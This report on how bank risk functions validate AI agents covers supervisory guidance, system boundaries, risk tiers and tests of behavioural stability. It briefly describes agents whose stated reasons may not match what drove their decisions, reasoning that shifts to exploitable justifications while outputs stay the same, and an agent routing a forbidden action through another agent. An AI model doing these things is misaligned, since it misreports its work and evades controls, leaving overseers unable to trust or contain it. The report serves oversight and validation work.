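# Independent validation of AI agents by the second line of defence: behavioural stability, human and market benchmarks, and controls on autonomy

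## The second line of defence and how it validates ordinary models

Model validation is the testing of a quantitative model by people who neither built it nor use it. Banks validate the models that score loan applicants, value securities and estimate how much capital they need, and US supervisors have issued guidance on the practice since at least 2000. Banks have now begun to deploy AI agents, which work through a task in several steps and can change a customer's record or place a trade themselves. The staff who validate models have to assess these agents too, with methods developed for simpler models that take in data and produce a number.

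### Three lines of defence in one bank

At a bank that makes personal loans, for example, the lending department builds a model that estimates how likely each applicant is to default, and uses it to decide whom to lend to and at what rate. The department earns the income from those loans, so it also owns the risk that they go bad, which makes it the first line of defence. The second line is a risk function outside the lending department, in this case a validation team under the chief risk officer. The team tests the model, challenges its assumptions and can restrict its use. Internal audit is the third line. Auditors check whether the lending department followed the bank's policy and whether the validation team did its job, without rebuilding the model themselves, and report their findings to the board.

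In *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter of its guidelines, the Basel Committee asks banks worldwide to apply this division to every kind of operational risk. The second line has to form its own view of the main risks in each business and of whether the key controls work. A small bank can achieve this by separating duties among its staff, while a larger one needs a risk function with its own reporting line. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, uses plainer terms: front line units, independent risk management and internal audit.

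The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) counts the second line as part of management in its revised scheme, which drops the words "of defence". The IIA argues that second-line staff cannot be fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line, because they support and challenge its decisions, and that only internal audit is fully independent. A validation team is therefore independent of the people who built the model but not fully independent of the management that employs both groups.

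### Model risk and the 2011 guidance

Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The definition comes from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of its cover letter. The agencies identify two causes. A model may have an error in its theory, data or code that makes its answers wrong even when it is used as intended. Or a bank may misuse a sound model, for example by applying a model of salaried borrowers to the self-employed. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), includes misunderstanding a model's limitations under the second cause. Complexity, uncertain inputs, wide use and large stakes raise the risk, and models that share data or assumptions can fail together.

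SR 11-7 shaped American practice for fifteen years, until the Federal Reserve replaced it in April 2026 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which excludes agentic AI from its scope. SR 11-7 is still the best place to learn the vocabulary. It defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be expert judgements as long as the output is quantitative.

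The guiding principle is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC define as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about the changes it needs. Writing a correct memorandum that nobody acts on does not meet this definition, so the agencies look for influence in a reviewer as well as competence and the right incentives.

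They also call for validators to test a model before its first use and for the bank to review it at least once a year after that. A material change to the model triggers new validation. If validators find serious deficiencies, the bank should bar the model, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed.

### The three parts of validation at work on a credit score

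SR 11-7 divides validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. The lending department's model illustrates all three below, with hypothetical figures. It estimates the probability *p* that a borrower will default within twelve months. It multiplies each of the applicant's characteristics (income, debts, missed payments and so on) by a weight, adds the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

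To evaluate conceptual soundness, the validator asks whether the model's approach is a sensible way to estimate default. The validator reads the developers' documentation, questions their choice of variables, compares the approach with alternatives, and checks that the past borrowers in the data resemble current applicants. The validator also does sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how the output changes. Suppose an applicant who spends 30% of her income on debt payments gets a default estimate of 5.0%, and the weight on that variable is 0.04 for each percentage point. At 31% the formula gives 5.2%, and at 40% it gives 7.3%. If the installed model returned 9% at 31%, the validator would suspect a fault in the code or an unintended interaction between variables.

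Ongoing monitoring begins when the lending department starts using the model. Some of it, which the Federal Reserve and OCC call process verification, checks that the data are still complete and accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. Some of it is benchmarking, which compares the model's results with those of an alternative. Suppose the model predicts an average default rate of 3.0% across 10,000 new loans, while a credit bureau's score implies 3.9% for the same borrowers. The gap does not prove the model wrong, because the bureau's score is also a prediction, but the bank has to find out what causes it. Close agreement would count in the model's favour, but the agencies warn against taking too much reassurance from it, and two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

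Monitoring also covers overrides, when a loan officer overrules the model's output. Suppose officers approve 400 applicants whom the model would have rejected, and the model's average predicted default rate for them is 12%, or 48 defaults. If only 20 default, the officers have been using information that the model lacks. According to the agencies, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is often a sign that the model needs revision.

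Outcomes analysis has to wait until the results are known. After twelve months the bank knows which of the 10,000 borrowers defaulted, and the validator can compare the predictions with what happened.

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | 95% range from chance alone | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 28–52 | 38 |
| B | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 45–75 | 66 |
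| C | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 81–119 | 131 |
| D | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 81–119 | 145 |
| All | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 267–333 | 380 |

Each range is the expected number of defaults plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which covers about 95% of results. If each of *n* loans defaults with probability *p*, the expected number is *np* and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For band C, the expected number is 2,000 × 0.05, or 100, and the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 9.7, so the range is 100 plus or minus 19.

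Bands A and B pass, but C and D fall well outside their ranges, so the model understates the risk of the riskier loans and the bank has probably charged those borrowers too little. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, since the actual default rate rises from 1.0% in band A to 2.2%, 6.6% and 14.5% in the bands that follow. A bank could keep using it to sort applicants but not to set prices. For reasons like this, the agencies separate tests of rank-ordering from tests of absolute accuracy. They recommend a range of tests because each has weaknesses.

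The calculation wrongly treats defaults as independent events. A rise in unemployment causes many borrowers to default in the same year, so the true range is wider than the table shows. A careful validator would therefore want more than one year of results before deciding whether the model is flawed or the year was unusually bad. The bureau's benchmark helps with that decision because its 3.9% was much closer to the actual 3.8% than the model's 3.0%, and the bank had it a year earlier.

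A comparison like this one counts as back-testing if it covers a period that the developers did not use to build the model and that is as long as the forecast horizon, here twelve months. Data that the developers set aside while building the model are no substitute. For models with longer horizons, the agencies suggest early-warning measures in the meantime. For loans, an obvious measure would be the share of borrowers who are already late by the third month.

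### What an agent does with a task

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and using tools with limited human direction. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, emphasise that agentic systems take consequential actions, whereas other models only produce predictions. (Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.) The core of such an agent is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage a word or so at a time. Other software around the language model supplies its tools, which are functions it can call to query a database, search documents or send a message.

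Suppose the lending department has an agent handle hardship requests. A borrower writes that her employer has cut her hours and asks to postpone some payments. The agent's goal is to resolve the request within the bank's hardship policy. The language model first writes a plan to look up the loan, confirm the loss of income, read the policy, decide, and reply. It then makes a tool call, a structured request containing the loan number, which the surrounding software runs against the loan database. The result, called an observation, shows that the borrower owes $8,400, has never missed a payment, and has $310 due in six days. The software adds this observation to the language model's input, and the model uses it to produce the next step.

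The agent makes a second tool call to read the payslips the borrower attached, and the observation is that her monthly pay has dropped from $3,200 to $1,900, or by 41%. It makes a third to retrieve the policy, which permits a two-month postponement when income has fallen by at least 30%. The agent then acts by entering a new payment schedule in the loan system and emailing the borrower about it. The agent's trajectory is the full record of these steps, including its tool calls and intermediate decisions.

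Nobody programmed the agent to take those steps in that order. On another occasion it might have read the policy first, or treated the low payslip as a single bad month and asked for another. It is also doubtful whether the agent is a model in the 2011 sense, because it produces a changed payment schedule, not an estimate. Sharma (2026), who works on model risk at Citigroup, suggests in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that the old definition may be too narrow for agents. He would keep the principles of independent validation and effective challenge but revise the tools.

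### The assumptions that an agent breaks

The credit model returns the same estimate every time it receives the same application, so a validator needs to try each input only once. A language model normally picks its next word at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, point out that in an agent this sampling happens at every step of the reasoning, so identical requests can lead to different tool calls in a different order. An agent with an independent 95% chance of taking the expected step at each of six points would follow the whole expected route in only about 74% of its runs (0.95⁶). Many of the other runs would do no harm, since it hardly matters whether the agent reads the payslips or the policy first. But one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good, and validation covers only the paths the agent happened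 to take during testing. The validator therefore needs to test behavioural stability by repeating and rewording the same task and comparing what the agent does.

A yearly review suits a model that does not change between reviews. The weights in the credit model change only when the developers change them, and the developers must then go back to the validators. An agent can change without any action by the bank, because an outside supplier usually controls the language model and updates it on its own schedule. Someone may also edit the agent's instructions without treating the edit as a model change. Sharma finds an assumption of stability between reviews built into SR 11-7, as do Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*. The criticism is a little harsh, because the agencies required ongoing monitoring in the 2011 text and expected banks to validate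 their use of vendors' products. But a bank can meet its duty to revalidate after a material change only if it knows about the change. An agent therefore needs checks on its live behaviour that can detect drift, and revalidation triggers, which are events that require retesting regardless of the review schedule.

When the credit model rejects an applicant, the validator can recalculate the decision by hand and see how much of the score came from debts and how much from missed payments. An agent's trajectory shows which tools it called and what they returned, but the reasons given between those steps are more text from the same language model, and the validator has no formula for recomputing them. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that an agent's results can stay the same while its reasoning shifts to a different and possibly exploitable justification, which a check on outputs alone would miss. Their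 evidence comes from a simulation, not an incident at a bank, but the possibility is enough to require a review of trajectories as well as results.

It also weakens two of the three parts of validation. Conceptual soundness is hard to judge when the validator cannot follow the design through to the decision. Outcomes analysis is harder because no later event shows whether two months was the right postponement for that borrower, the way a default shows whether a forecast of default was right. The 2011 guidance offers a partial answer in its treatment of vendors that withhold their code, where the Federal Reserve and OCC tell banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. For an agent, the natural benchmark is the work of people who do the same job or, if it trades or invests, the market's results, and each comparison needs its own tests.

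Last, the credit model's estimate has no effect until a loan officer or a fixed approval rule acts on it. An officer can catch a mistake before then, and the record of overrides shows the validator how often officers do. The hardship agent had changed the payment schedule and written to the borrower before anyone checked its work. Narayanan and Nagaraj observe that two equally accurate agents can carry very different risks if one can only read data and the other can write to a trading system, and that traditional model risk management has no terms for the difference. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection cannot replace prevention against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes a good part of its conclusion, namely that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, but this assumption fits a payment that nobody can recall far better than it fits a wrong number in a file. Measuring accuracy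 does not show whether the bank could have prevented such an action, so the validator has to test the controls on the agent's delegated authority (the actions it may take without further approval). These tests check whether the agent's permissions hold when it attempts something outside them, and whether staff can stop it in time.

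## Setting the scope of a review: supervisory rules, system boundary and risk tier

Before testing the hardship agent, the validator has to decide which rules apply to the review, which parts of the system it covers and how thorough it should be. These questions seldom arise for a credit model, because supervisors have defined what a model is, the model has a version number and a file of weights, and its importance grows with the size of the loan book. For an agent, all three questions are open, and US supervisors have left most of the decisions to banks.

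### What US supervisors ask of banks

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shared text that they issued separately. The Federal Reserve's version is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC's is *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but they aimed the guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its rules.

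The guidance also excludes agents. In a footnote, the agencies call agentic AI and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) "novel and rapidly evolving" and place both outside the guidance. They leave the controls to each bank's own risk management and governance. Other AI stays in scope, so the guidance still applies to the lending department's credit model, even if the developers rebuild it with machine learning. It does not apply to the hardship agent. If the agent consults the credit score before it postpones a payment, the validator has federal guidance for the score but only the bank's own policy for the agent's decision.

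The exclusion changes little legally, because SR 26-2 does not bind banks even on the models it covers. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they may still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The exclusion probably matters more inside the bank. If a bank copied the supervisors' definition of a model into its own policy, its validators may have no mandate to review an agent, and the lending department could refuse the review. The review therefore starts with the bank's policy, which has to name agents and give the second line the power to test and restrict them.

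### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed agents again on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following Executive Order 14434, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI. The term covers the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer service chatbots, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

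The bulletin introduces a framework for examiners, the OCC staff who inspect banks. Its sixteen components include permitted use, risk classification, human oversight, vendor risk, testing, and internal audit and independent challenge. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that the OCC phrases them in permissive language. A bank "may" document what an agent is for, who can invoke it, which data it can reach and what actions it could take. Certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive", and the bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the possible consequences, the pace of change, the system's variable behaviour and its reliance on outside models. In November the OCC in effect restored much of what the agencies had removed in April, as matters for an examiner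 to consider.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, and that the agency intends to update it regularly. Banks will surely read it anyway, because it gives them some insight into what examiners may consider, as Morrison Foerster point out. A validation team can use the framework's components as a list of likely questions but cannot cite them as requirements when the lending department disputes a finding, so the team's authority has to come from the bank's own policy and the people who enforce it.

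A department would also have no support from US agencies if it argued that the language model is the supplier's responsibility. In September 2026 the agencies proposed guidance on suppliers to replace a 2023 text that they now consider too detailed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a bank would still be liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities.

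### International and national guidance elsewhere

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has drawn up twelve sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. It consulted on them in June 2026 and released the final report in mid-October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). According to a summary of the June draft (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI*), the first four practices concern governance across the whole institution. They stress the role of the board and senior managers in deciding whether to adopt a technology and on what scale. Other practices cover development and deployment.

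The FSB's consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), does not bind banks. It carries the board's standard notice that its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. Orrick (2026), another law firm, adds that the FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard or write them for the risks of frontier models (the most capable models available), although some would help with those risks. This limits their usefulness to a bank whose agents run on frontier models. Still, Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence supervisors, and advises financial institutions to compare their governance with the FSB's framework and keep a central inventory of their AI systems.

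National rules differ in whether an agent counts as a model. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so an agent fits it more easily than the American definition. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines that cover AI as such, including agents, and would ask firms to keep an inventory and assess how much each use matters. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's (APRA) binding standard on operational risk, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025 and applies to a bank's critical operations whatever technology runs them. The same agent could therefore fall under an international bank's model risk rules in London but not in New York. The simplest solution is a single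 internal policy that meets the stricter reading.

### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

One argument for flexibility is that older methods such as the yearly review suit agents poorly. Another is that guidance tends to become an obligation in practice. The OCC explained in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models annually, so some banks or examiners had presumably read it that way. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, regulators set new standards for supervisory warnings in August 2026 to direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. Detailed rules for agents would push examiners back towards process and documentation. The agencies also presented the exclusion as interim, and said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic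 AI "in the near future".

Critics reply that banks are already deploying agents. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 leaves open who governs these systems, and that the work falls to every existing function from procurement to internal audit. It asks whether bankers could name the individual accountable for each agent in a critical process without first making a phone call. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has attacked the higher bar for supervisory criticism, warning that it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

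Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) make the most developed criticism in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose first author once led the OCC as acting comptroller. They argue that banks, vendors and regulators have no common way to state what an agent may do, how independently and within what limits, and that the exclusion made this worse. Without a common framework, supervisors cannot compare one bank's agents with another's or spot outliers. If a serious incident happens before one exists, Hsu and colleagues expect a crude regulatory response that would also hold back useful agents.

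Their draft dates from September, and the OCC's November framework has since narrowed the gap by giving examiners a common list of topics and a lexicon. But the OCC does not expect banks to use it, so two banks can still describe the same agent in different terms. The case for flexibility is persuasive for controls, which should differ between a small lender and a global bank. It is much weaker for descriptions, because a bank can use a standard form to record what its agent is allowed to do and still choose its own safeguards.

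### The system boundary

Even excellent test results from the language model's supplier describe only one part of the hardship agent, so the validator still has much to review if the lending department provides them. The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it can call, the records it can read and what its login allows it to change. Hsu and colleagues therefore assess the deployment, meaning one agent as one institution has set it up at a particular time.

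The validator needs an inventory entry that records each part and how it can change. The hardship agent's might look like this.

| Part | In the hardship agent | How it can change while the agent is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A supplier's model and its version | The supplier can update it under the same name |
| Instructions and surrounding software | The standing instructions, and the program that runs the tool calls | Staff can edit them, with effect from the next request |
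| Tools | Loan lookup, payslip reader, policy search, schedule entry, email | Another team can alter a tool or add one to a shared catalogue |
| Data | Loan records, payslips, the hardship policy | Loan records change all day, and anyone with editing rights can change the policy |
| Memory | Notes from the borrower's earlier requests | The agent adds to them with every case |
| Permissions | Read any personal loan; postpone up to two payments | An administrator can widen them |
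| Human reviewers | Two employees who take the cases the agent refers | Staffing and workload vary from day to day |
| Accountable owner | The head of loan servicing | Only when the bank reassigns the role |

The inventory can record a value for some parts of the system. If the entry gives the limit as two payments and the live system allows three, somebody has made a change and should explain it. Any value recorded for the data or the memory would be out of date within minutes, so the entry should instead record rules, such as who may edit the hardship policy, what the agent may write in its notes and how long the notes last. The validator can then test whether those rules are followed.

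The hardship policy shows why data belongs inside the boundary. If someone in the policy team lowers the required fall in income from 30% to 20%, a borrower whose pay has dropped by 25% starts to qualify, even though nobody has changed the agent itself. Even if the change is proper, the validator's earlier tests no longer describe what the agent does, and the validator will not know this unless the inventory lists the policy as part of the agent.

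Human reviewers belong inside the system boundary for a similar reason. If the agent refers 40 doubtful cases a day to two employees, each has 24 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. If requests surge and the agent refers 160, each has six minutes per case, so a bank that relied on careful review loses much of it even though the software hasn't changed.

Some agents also pass work to other agents. Suppose the hardship agent can ask a collections agent to stop calling a borrower. Hsu and colleagues want the record to show how the two communicate, what each may delegate, how credentials pass between them and what the collections agent may do on the hardship agent's behalf. Without that record, the bank could forbid the hardship agent from taking an action but leave it able to have the collections agent do it.

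### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, that turns the vague question of whether an agent is reliable into a claim that a test can disprove. The claim is that the agent functions reliably within a stated operating boundary. For a deployment *D*, they write the boundary as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

Here *T* is the autonomy tier, or how much the agent does without a person. *O* is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the classes of action the bank permits and prohibits, and *C* is the control envelope, the set of safeguards that contain the agent.

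The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4. At T0 the system can only read or suggest. At T1 a person starts each action separately, and at T2 the agent carries out a task of several steps but a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Hsu and colleagues consider the main risk at T3 to be the handoff to a person, which has to happen at the right moment and reach someone able to take over. At T4 nobody approves actions as they happen, software blocks anything outside the limits, and the system has to reach a safe state when it cannot continue. Their example of T4 is a card-fraud system that declines payments within milliseconds.

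The hardship agent is at T3 if it refers doubtful cases to staff. Its domain might be written requests from existing personal-loan customers who attach payslips. It may read records, postpone up to two payments and email the borrower, but may not change an interest rate or write off debt. Its control envelope might consist of a software limit on postponements, a complete log and a switch that suspends the agent.

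Each part of the claim can be tested. The tier is wrong if the validator finds in the logs that staff accept whatever the agent refers to them without real review. The stated domain is wrong if the agent goes ahead with a business loan, and the stated control envelope is wrong if the switch exists in the documents but not in the running system. The claim about actions is wrong if the agent's login permits it to change an interest rate, even if the agent has never tried. That last test suits the second line well because the validator can find the fault by inspecting permissions, without waiting for a bad decision.

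The full Profile adds more to the boundary:

*P*(*D*) = {*S*(*D*), *E*, *F*, *V*, *I*}

*E* is the evidence and its sources. *F* is a set of minimum standards, called floors. Failing a safety floor blocks the Profile, however well the agent performs on average. *V* states how long the claim remains valid and which changes would void it or require partial retesting. *I* identifies the issuer, the agent and the method. Hsu and colleagues deliberately keep the Profile as a structured claim with its evidence attached, rather than reducing it to a single score.

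The strength of a Profile depends on who produced the evidence. At Level 1 the institution asserts the claim from its own records. At Level 2 it tests the agent in the agent's own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. A separate Benchmarked Profile reports results under reference conditions, so that institutions can compare them. A second-line team that received only a Level 1 Profile from the lending department would have a useful inventory entry but no validation, so it would still need to run the tests itself.

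One weakness of the proposal is that a bank can make the claim easier to meet by defining the domain narrowly. If 30% of real hardship requests arrive without payslips, a Profile limited to requests with payslips does not cover nearly a third of the agent's work, unless the agent turns those requests away. The validator should therefore compare the stated domain with live traffic before testing anything inside it. Hsu and colleagues also confine the Profile to operational reliability, so other reviews have to check whether the agent treats different groups of borrowers fairly and complies with lending law. Three of the six contributors work at MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks and has an interest in a common standard. That is no reason to dismiss the idea, which a bank can adopt without any outside body.

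The number of agents poses a more practical problem. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, and that JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable platforms. No validation team can examine agents one at a time on that scale. A fault in a shared tool, or a login template that grants too much access, would affect every agent that uses it, and a review of any single agent could easily miss it.

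Their answer is a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built on the platform can do. The platform has to enforce a maximum autonomy tier in software, keep a closed list of approved tools, prevent agents from reaching data outside their authorised context, and keep an unalterable record of the limits in force for each session. Each agent's own Profile inherits these controls and becomes void if the platform breaches its ceiling. The validator tries to break the controls from within ordinary sessions, and a single success is enough to show that the platform does not contain its agents. A pass shows only that the platform does contain them, and gives no assurance about the quality of their work. But it lets the second line test containment once and save its detailed reviews for the agents that matter most.

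### Assigning a risk tier

The bank chooses those agents by sorting its agents into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that classification may depend on potential consequences, human oversight and the transfer of agency, meaning how far the decision has moved from a person to the system. Technical sophistication matters less. Morrison Foerster also lists reversibility, data sensitivity, the scope of the agent's permissions and its links to other systems among the factors.

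For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Suppose the simple agent pays suppliers' invoices of up to $10,000 whenever the invoice matches a purchase order. It makes 2,000 payments a day, averaging $3,000, and a fault makes it pay 1% of them twice, so it overpays $60,000 a day across 20 invoices. If the accounts department reconciles payments every five working days, the bank overpays $300,000 before anyone notices. If suppliers return 60% of that, the bank loses $120,000.

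The drafting assistant runs on a far more capable model and prepares 200 credit memoranda a day for the bank's analysts. It makes a material error in 10% of them, also 20 a day. The analysts read every draft and catch 18 of the errors, so two reach the file. The assistant's error rate is ten times the payment agent's, but an analyst reviews each draft before an error can do harm, and the bank can correct a draft at no cost.

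SR 26-2, the April guidance, covers neither system, because the payment agent follows fixed rules with no financial theory behind them and the assistant is generative AI. A bank that validated only the systems covered by the guidance would examine neither, although one of them moves $6 million a day.

The contrast does not always hold, as the OCC acknowledges by writing "could". If the memoranda support loans of $5 million each, two undetected errors a day might eventually cost far more than the duplicate payments. A validator should therefore start from the worst plausible result that an agent's permissions allow, and lower the tier only for safeguards that have passed a test. The validator should not average separate scores for consequence, reversibility and agency, because good scores for consequence and agency could hide the fact that an action is irreversible. This method might give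 the systems discussed so far the following tiers.

| System | Worst plausible result | Can the bank undo it? | Who decides? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | A flawed memorandum contributes to a bad loan | Yes, until the bank lends | An analyst | Medium; low if tests confirm careful review |
| Hardship agent that only recommends | An employee follows bad advice | Yes, before the reply goes out | An employee | Low if tests confirm careful review |
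| Hardship agent that acts | Many borrowers receive a wrong refusal or schedule | Partly: a corrected schedule does not repair a default that has already happened | The agent | High |
| Invoice payment agent | Thousands of duplicate or false payments | Only if the recipients return the money | The agent | High |

The two versions of the hardship agent can run on the same language model with almost the same instructions. They differ in one permission. The lending department can lower the tier by giving up that permission, but it must then pay someone to approve each reply. The department also has a reason to describe its agent as low-risk, because that means fewer tests and an earlier launch. It can propose the tier, but the second line should make the final decision.

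The tier determines how much work follows. For a low-tier agent, an inventory entry and a periodic check that its use has not changed may be enough, much as SR 26-2 allows for immaterial models. For higher-consequence uses, the OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The tier should also affect when validation must be complete. SR 26-2 lets a bank use a model before then if the need is urgent and the bank applies suitable limits. A bank might reasonably extend that to the drafting assistant, but doing so would be much harder to justify for the payment agent, because its mistakes may be impossible to reverse by the time validation is finished.

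A tier can also become wrong without any technical change. If the analysts grow used to good drafts and approve them unread, all 20 errors a day reach the file instead of two, and the assistant is in practice writing the bank's credit assessments.

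## Testing whether an agent behaves the same way across repeated and altered runs

The hardship agent that acts on its own is in the high tier, so a validator cannot approve it just because it handled a few requests well. It might act differently if given the same requests again. An agent's behavioural stability is the degree to which it takes equivalent actions when someone repeats a task, rewords it or runs it at another time. In its sound practices for AI adoption, the FSB defines stability similarly, as how reliable a system's outputs are over time, including whether the same task or query produces different outputs at different times. The FSB adds that a system may be able to do a task, but not consistently enough for anyone to rely on it.

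In one of the FSB's examples, a financial institution starts with a few agents for simple operational tasks. Its staff test every task the agents are allowed to do and repeat the tests at different times to look for deviations. Meanwhile, the institution keeps the agents away from financial accounts, customers and compliance work. The example is sensible but omits how many times to repeat the tests and what counts as a deviation, and a validator needs both before the first run.

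### Why identical requests lead to different actions

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model scores every candidate for the next word, and a setting called temperature determines how strongly the software favours the highest-scoring candidate. With two candidates, the chance of picking the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)), where *d* is the gap between the scores and *T* is the temperature. If "postpone" scores 0.5 more than "refer", the model picks "postpone" 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 92% of the time at 0.2. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring candidate.

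A temperature of zero should therefore make a model repeat itself exactly, yet hosted models often don't. Computers round the results when they add numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A supplier's server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The effect is tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two candidate words with almost equal scores, and the text then continues from a different word.

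The company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times, at a temperature of zero, to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, as Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) report in *LLM Output Drift*. The company traced the variation mainly to batch size and eliminated it by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. A bank that pays a supplier for each call to a model cannot rewrite those calculations itself, and it may not control the temperature either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that suppliers do not let users set the temperature for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

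Tools also add variation. The loan record may have changed since the last run, the payslip reader may time out, and the policy search may return the same passages in a different order. Khatchadourian and Franco found that a temperature of zero was not enough to make results consistent in their earlier runs, partly because the order of the retrieved documents varied, so they wrote fixed rules for sorting them.

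Small differences can then grow, because the agent builds each step on the ones before it. Suppose the hardship agent searches the policy for "reduced hours" in one run and "loss of employment income" in another. The first search finds the rule about a 30% fall in income, and the agent postpones two payments. The second finds a clause on redundancy that requires a letter from the former employer. The agent asks the borrower for this letter, which she cannot supply because she still has her job, and her $310 payment falls due while she tries to explain.

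### Results, trajectories and reasons

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes between reproducing the outcome of a decision, the process that led to it, and the exact trace. Most validators don't need the exact trace, but an agent can reproduce the outcome without reproducing the process. For example, the hardship agent could postpone two payments in all ten runs, but in three of them guess without consulting the policy.

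The validator needs to compare the agent's stated reasons separately from its decisions. Suppose the agent refuses the same borrower twice, once because her income fell too little and once because it could not read her payslip. She can fix only the second problem, by sending a clearer copy. The validator can have the agent record the policy clause and the facts behind each decision in fixed fields, then compare the fields across runs.

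An agent can give the same reason in every run without that reason being the true one. The FSB mentions research in which a language model described one set of steps but may have used another. The validator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. For example, if the agent says it granted a postponement because pay fell from $3,200 to $1,900, the validator can change the new pay to $2,400, a fall of only 25%. If the agent still grants the postponement and cites the fall in income, that reason did not explain the decision.

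This kind of test also catches an agent that is stable but wrong. An agent that postponed two payments for everybody, regardless of their requests, would pass any test of repetition. Han reports a similar result with real credit applications, where a system's results were perfectly reproducible but it could no longer tell cases apart. The validator therefore needs to include some changes that should not affect the decision and others that should reverse it.

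### When variation is harmless

Lending staff may object that these tests hold the agent to a standard no employee meets. Two good employees would word an email differently and open files in a different order, and nobody would call either unstable. The FSB accepts that generative AI can produce a range of acceptable outputs. Rabanser and colleagues also concede that similar trajectories may be undesirable in open-ended creative work, and let users leave trajectories out of the consistency score.

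The objection is right about wording and order, and the validator can meet it by defining which actions count as equivalent before testing starts. Two runs of the hardship agent might be equivalent if they meet three conditions: both postpone the same number of payments or both refer the case to staff, their emails give the same dates and amounts, and in both the agent read the payslips and the policy before it changed the loan record. The agent may then vary its phrasing, read the policy before the payslips, or look up the loan twice without the runs counting as different.

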